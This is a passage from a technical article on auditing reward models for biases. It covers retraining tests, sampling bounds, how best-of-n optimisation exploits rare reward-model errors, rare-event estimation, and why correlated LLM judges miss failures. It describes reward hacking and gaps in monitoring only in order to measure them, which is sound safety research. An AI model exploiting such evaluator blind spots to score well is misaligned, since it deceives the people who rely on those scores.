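The decisive test is to change the suspected origin, retrain with everything else fixed, and measure the bias again on fresh pairs. In the padding example at the start, balancing the lengths reduced the reward model's gap from 0.8 to 0.2. To find out whether the remaining 0.2 comes from the base model, the investigator repeats both runs with another one. Suppose both base models produce scores with the same spread:

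| Base model | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The imbalance adds 0.6 to the bias with either base model, and the first base model adds 0.2 with either dataset. If the second model had instead scored 0.2 on the original data, the imbalance would add 0.6 to the first model's bias and 0.2 to the second's. The effect of the imbalance would then depend on the base model, so there would be no single correct way to divide the bias between data and base model.

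She should repeat each run with different random seeds, because a difference of 0.2 means little if runs that differ only in their seed vary by that much. When she removes or relabels pairs, she also needs a control run that does the same to an equal number of randomly chosen pairs.

Movva and colleagues ran this kind of test on the preference against refusals in LMArena's votes. A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. After they flipped the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, it scored 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. This is good evidence that the reward model learned from the votes to prefer unsafe answers. The gain probably overstates how much these 1,000 votes contributed, because flipping a label also adds an example of the opposite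 preference. Deleting the pairs would give a cleaner estimate of their effect, though flipping the labels may be a better way to fix the model.

Retraining one reward model can take little compute. Min and colleagues trained theirs on a single graphics processor. But the number of runs grows quickly, and testing two base models on two datasets with three seeds per combination already takes 12. Leaving out each pair in PRISM in turn would take about 57,900 runs, which is why Verhoeven and colleagues used only 25 models and why influence functions avoid retraining altogether. A practical compromise is to use influence or data features to choose a group of suspect pairs, then retrain once or twice without the whole group.

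Many investigators can't retrain the reward model because the developer hasn't released the data, but they can still test some explanations. If new raters shown counterfactual pairs prefer the version without the attribute, the original raters probably didn't favor the attribute either, provided that the two groups are similar and follow the same instructions. If the base model gives both versions of an answer about the same probability, the error is less likely to be a simple carry-over from pretraining. Investigators can also compare two reward models trained on the same data from different base models, although the developer may have changed other settings as well.

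An investigator who has the training data but no budget for retraining can check whether the attribute ever differs between the two responses in a pair. If it never does, no label rewarded it directly, and the remaining possible causes are the base model and generalisation from something similar. Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces may be such a case, since ordinary answers almost never contain them. The reward model could have learned the preference from another kind of unusual spacing, or from a difference that nobody would think to describe as spacing.

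## What a search can establish when the inputs cannot be enumerated

An investigator can score every one-token response to a prompt, but not every response of ordinary length. If she searches a small fraction of these longer responses and finds a fault, she knows the fault exists, but if she finds none, what she can conclude depends on how she searched.

### What clean samples rule out

The simplest search is to draw responses at random and check each one. If a fraction p of responses are failures, n independent samples contain none with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 3.0. If 10,000 samples contain no failures, an investigator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 responses in 10,000 are failures. A single failure in the sample would raise that limit to 4.7 in 10,000.

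The samples have to be independent. If she draws 100 responses to each of 100 prompts and the fault depends on the prompt, she has closer to 100 independent samples, and the limit is nearer 3 in 100. The limit also applies only to the policy and the kinds of prompt she sampled. Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces reverses on workplace emails, so a clean sample of emails would not be evidence about political questions.

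She also has to define a failure. Counting only wrong responses with top scores is too narrow, because a bad response with a mediocre score can also do harm, as Shang and colleagues show. If the untrained policy writes such a response more often than the best one, and the bad response scores above the policy's average, training can stall near it for a while even though the best response scores higher.

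### How optimisation defeats the bound

Suppose a fraction p of a policy's responses to a prompt are wrong but outscore all the right ones. Best-of-n picks a wrong response whenever the n samples include at least one of these, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Failure rate p | Best-of-16 | Best-of-1,000 | Best-of-10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.48% | 26% | 95% |

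The 95% and the sampling limit come from the same formula. A sample of 10,000 with no failures can't rule out a fault that best-of-10,000 would hit 95% of the time.

To be confident that best-of-n fails less than 1% of the time, an investigator needs about 300n clean samples, or 300,000 for best-of-1,000. The investigator can instead check only the responses that best-of-1,000 selects. If 300 of those are all clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is again about 1%. The policy still has to generate 300,000 responses, but people only have to read 300.

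The table assumes every prompt has the same failure rate. If the failures are concentrated in 1% of prompts, each with a rate of 1 in 100, the average is still 1 in 10,000. Best-of-1,000 then fails on about 1% of prompts instead of 9.5%, but on those prompts it fails almost every time.

Theoretical results also suggest that rare, large errors matter more than the average error. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves an upper bound on the regret of best-of-n, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best attainable. The bound grows with the reward model's largest error on any response. The paper also analyses a softer version of best-of-n that favours high-scoring responses without always picking the top one. This version has a tighter regret bound when the reward model is prone to over-optimisation, and it helped in an experiment with a weak reward model.

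*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which best-of-n with a large n can pick the worst of the sampled responses, even though the reward model's average squared error is small. A response that is a quarter as common as another can have twice the error and still add the same amount to that average. Errors can therefore grow steadily as responses get rarer, and a larger sample is likely to include more of the rare ones.

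### What low average error guarantees

A reward model's low error on its training or test data does guarantee something about a trained policy, but only if the policy's responses resemble those data. Let C be the largest factor by which any response is more common under the policy than in the data. Then

average error under the policy ≤ C × average error on the data

If the data are the untrained policy's own responses, best-of-n keeps C at or below n. If the average error on those responses is 0.01 points, the average error under best-of-16 is at most 0.16 points, while under best-of-1,000 it could reach 10. Reinforcement learning puts no such limit on C. If the trained policy writes a response that the data never contain, C is infinite and the inequality no longer bounds the error.

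A low enough average error would rule out every large error if the data covered every response. If the data contain all one-token responses equally often and the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, the average error must be below 1/256,000 of a point to guarantee that no single error exceeds 1 point. For two-token responses, it must be below about one 66-billionth of a point, and nobody could measure an average that precisely without scoring nearly all of the responses.

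*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a similar result for training with a penalty for drifting. It assumes that a developer corrects a judge's scores using some responses with known true rewards. The bound on regret depends on the variance of the error that remains on these labelled responses, which shrinks as labels accumulate. It also depends on a coverage factor, which measures how well the labelled responses cover the policies between those that the corrected judge and the true reward would produce. If rewards are bounded, the error is too, but the coverage factor can still be arbitrarily large, so the paper concentrates on choosing which responses to label.

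A better learning algorithm can't remove this problem in the worst case. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), for every learning method there is some true reward that forces regret of order

√(C ε) + R √(C log|F| / N)

C again measures coverage, though it is defined differently, and ε is the error left because the learner can't represent the true reward exactly. R is the largest possible reward, |F| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and N is the number of training examples. Quadrupling N halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged, while quadrupling C doubles both. The proof uses the least favourable true reward, so real cases may be milder. The paper also cites a regression method that avoids this amplification when measured against an error limit that holds for every response.

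She should sample again as training proceeds, because a clean sample from the untrained policy is weak evidence about the trained one. If a sample from the trained policy is also clean, the 3/n limit applies again for that version.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion failure, she would need about 3 billion random samples. Importance sampling can need far fewer, because it draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change:

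estimate = mean of [ P(x)/Q(x) if x causes the failure, otherwise 0 ], with x drawn from Q

P(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution, and Q(x) is its probability under the new one. If half the inputs drawn from Q cause the failure, and each of those inputs is 500,000 times as likely under Q as under P, the estimated failure rate under P is 0.5/500,000, or one in a million.

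Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a chosen token would be a model's top prediction on random inputs. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and drew the inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. To get reference values, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution and kept tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

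One kind of importance sampling uses gradients to sample tokens that make the failure more likely, treating each position separately. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, with token swaps adapted from GCG. A search for failures can therefore also estimate their probability if the investigator can compute P(x)/Q(x) for each input x it finds, where P is the original input distribution and Q is the distribution the search samples from.

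A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find a failing input. It records the final activations for ordinary inputs and splits each activation into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder. It combines every such part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. The count is reliable only if the two parts are independent. The fourth method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

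Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD, while the normal distribution barely beat guessing the same probability for every token. The method that treats positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. An investigator wouldn't have those probabilities, so the comparison makes the methods look better than they would in practice.

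In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the estimates on the same models without that adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that triggered them. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. A safety investigator would usually prefer an overestimate, since an estimate of zero looks like evidence that the failure doesn't occur.

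The paper's own method splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. It starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, randomly changes copies of them while rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the cutoff, and repeats. If one in ten activations passes at each of nine steps, the estimated probability is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. The method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did better when over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, while QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more. The method can also find activations that no actual text produces.

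The reference values for the rarest events are uncertain too. In 4.3 billion samples, a one-in-a-billion event occurs about four times, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits.

Other researchers have studied more ordinary output. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies whole completions and estimates probability densities orders of magnitude below what direct sampling can measure. The distributions it finds are far from normal, with rare outcomes more likely than a normal curve would predict. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often a fixed agentic model produces a rare event in response to a fixed input.

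To use such methods on a reward model, an investigator needs a definition of failure that a computer can check. It is easy to check whether a score exceeds some threshold, but harder to check whether the response deserves that score. Wu and Hilton point out that the definition can include another model's verdict, such as GPT-4's answer when asked whether some code has bugs. The methods then estimate how often GPT-4 reports a bug, which may differ from how often the code has one.

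### Extrapolating to a larger number of prompts

A test on 1,000 prompts can miss a failure that appears among the next 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict such failures on commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each query, they measure the probability that the model produces a particular unwanted output, even if it usually doesn't. Then they look at how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries.

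Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. For large n, extreme value theory suggests that

−ln(−ln Q(n)) ≈ a + b ln n

They fit a and b to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor, which is two thirds in the invented example below. The first two rows are measured and the last two are forecast.

| One query in | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
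|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of the worst query on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the probabilities.

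Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test used whole answers, sampled repeatedly from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and counted how many contained the keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and they assume that the later queries come from the same distribution. An investigator could apply the method to an evaluator by measuring, for each prompt, how often the policy writes a wrong response that the evaluator overrates. A thousand prompts might be enough to forecast the highest rate among 100,000. But the forecast would apply only to the policy as tested. Training on the evaluator's scores changes the policy, so the investigator would have to repeat the measurement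 during training, as with plain sampling.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all and compare the bounds with the actual accuracy. The 151 models trained for the paper had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

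Each model has a single attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the input. Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the layer attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They then used the layer's structure to prove that the model gets an input right if it gets right every sequence containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from that input. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with up to three distinct numbers, and it can assume the worst order for each.

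Shorter proofs group many small numbers together and assume the worst case for the whole group. The table gives the average accuracy each proof guarantees and roughly how many arithmetic operations it takes.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group the small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
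| Group them, but with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

The guarantees hold even if the researchers misunderstood the model, because the proof allows for the worst case in everything their explanation leaves out. A bad explanation only weakens the guarantee. This is an advantage over labels for sparse autoencoder features, which can mislead without warning.

A guarantee of 95.3% is still much too weak to withstand optimisation, since it allows nearly one input in 20 to fail. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would have put a tighter limit on these models' error rate, though there would be a small chance that the limit was wrong.

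The bigger obstacle is the size of the model. Each approximation leaves a small error that looks like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where these errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately before multiplying them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. The problem would probably be far worse in a reward model, which has dozens of layers. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of the typical case instead.

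Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tried this on a simpler type of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their program starts with the mean and spread of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how these and more detailed statistics change at each layer, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computation. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer. But these networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs, so the result doesn't show that the method works on a trained language model.

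A proof of correctness also needs a formal definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for human preference. For a reward model, researchers could more realistically try to prove a narrow property, for example that extra spaces never change a score by more than 0.1.

### When the reference standard shares the fault

The sampling limits above assume that the judge recognises every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, finding none in n samples gives an upper limit of 3/(s n) on the failure rate. The Llama judge confirmed 24% of Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B and people confirmed 83%, so s was at most about 0.29 if the people were right. At that rate, 10,000 clean samples would give a limit of about 10 failures in 10,000 instead of 3. If the judge never recognises a particular fault, s is zero for that fault and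 a clean sample puts no limit on how often it occurs.

To find out what the judge misses, people have to check some of the responses it passed. If they check 300 at random and all are right, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the passed responses are failures. That limit is the same whether the judge passed 10,000 responses or a million, so collecting more of its verdicts can't lower it.

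Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If two judges each miss 20% of failures, 4% of failures get past both when their errors are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that in up to 28% of comparisons between AI systems, a test that treated every vote as independent showed one system to be significantly better, while a test that allowed for correlated votes on the same item did not.

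Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the errors of such judges were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and also between more accurate models. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement, but both are evidence against assuming independence.

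A large panel of LLM judges has the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared the outputs of 32 judges with human labels on three language-reasoning tasks.

| Task | Best single judge | Majority of 32 | Items on which all 32 disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-m | 72.0% | 68.6% | 38 |
| SNLI | 85.3% | 86.5% | 8 |
| αNLI | 93.5% | 93.0% | 4 |

If the judges' errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item in each task. The study points out that some items may be harder than others, which would also make errors coincide. The human label may also be wrong on some of these items. Still, an investigator who took a unanimous panel as proof would contradict the human label on every one of them.

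A different kind of automated grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible reasons include shared training, reading the rubric too literally, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but the data couldn't distinguish between them.

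A person or an answer-checking program is more likely to make different mistakes from the evaluator. But people can share a reward model's faults, as with the LMArena voters who preferred unsafe answers to refusals. A search for disagreement between the evaluator and the reference will also find errors in the reference, so someone should check both the failures it reports and the responses it passes.

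### What to report

"We searched and found no failures" could describe an afternoon of guessing or a month of reinforcement learning. The reader needs enough detail to work out what the search could have missed. Here is an invented example for a reward model:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Distribution | One response to each of 10,000 how-to questions in English, written by the untrained policy |
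| Definition of failure | A wrong response that scores above a correct one |
| Reference standard | One judge, with people checking 300 of the responses it passed |
| Method and budget | Random sampling, then 50 runs of a gradient search with 256,000 scores each |
| Access | The reward model's weights, but not its training data |
| Recall | The search found 17 of 20 planted biases |
| Result | No failures found by the judge, the people or the gradient search |

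Finding no failures in 10,000 samples suggests a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000, but only if the judge catches every failure. The human checks support only a limit of 1%, and both limits apply only to how-to questions and the untrained policy. At a 1% failure rate, 63% of 100-sample batches would contain at least one failure, which best-of-100 could select.

The gradient search adds no limit of its own, because nobody knows how its strings relate to those a policy would write. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can also miss real failures by searching in the wrong place. The recall test gives some idea of how much it misses. Finding 17 of 20 planted biases gives a 95% interval of 62% to 97% for recall, but that interval applies only to biases like the planted ones.

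The level of access to the model matters most when a search finds nothing. In Anthropic's auditing exercise, the team that could only query the model never found the cause, so finding nothing through queries alone is weak evidence that no fault exists. A report that estimates the probability of a rare failure should also state whether the method tends to overestimate or underestimate it. An estimate of zero from importance sampling may mean only that the search never found a failing input.
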